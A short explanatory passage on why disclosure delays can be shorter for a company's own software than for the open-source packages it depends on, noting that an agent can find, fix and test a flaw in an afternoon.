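The delay should be shorter for a company's own software. The shop can have an agent find a flaw, repair it and add a security test in one afternoon, and its customers will get the repaired website without installing anything. It has less control over the open-source packages its website depends on, because it has to wait for the maintainers to fix a flaw, or patch its own copy and keep that patch working through every later update.
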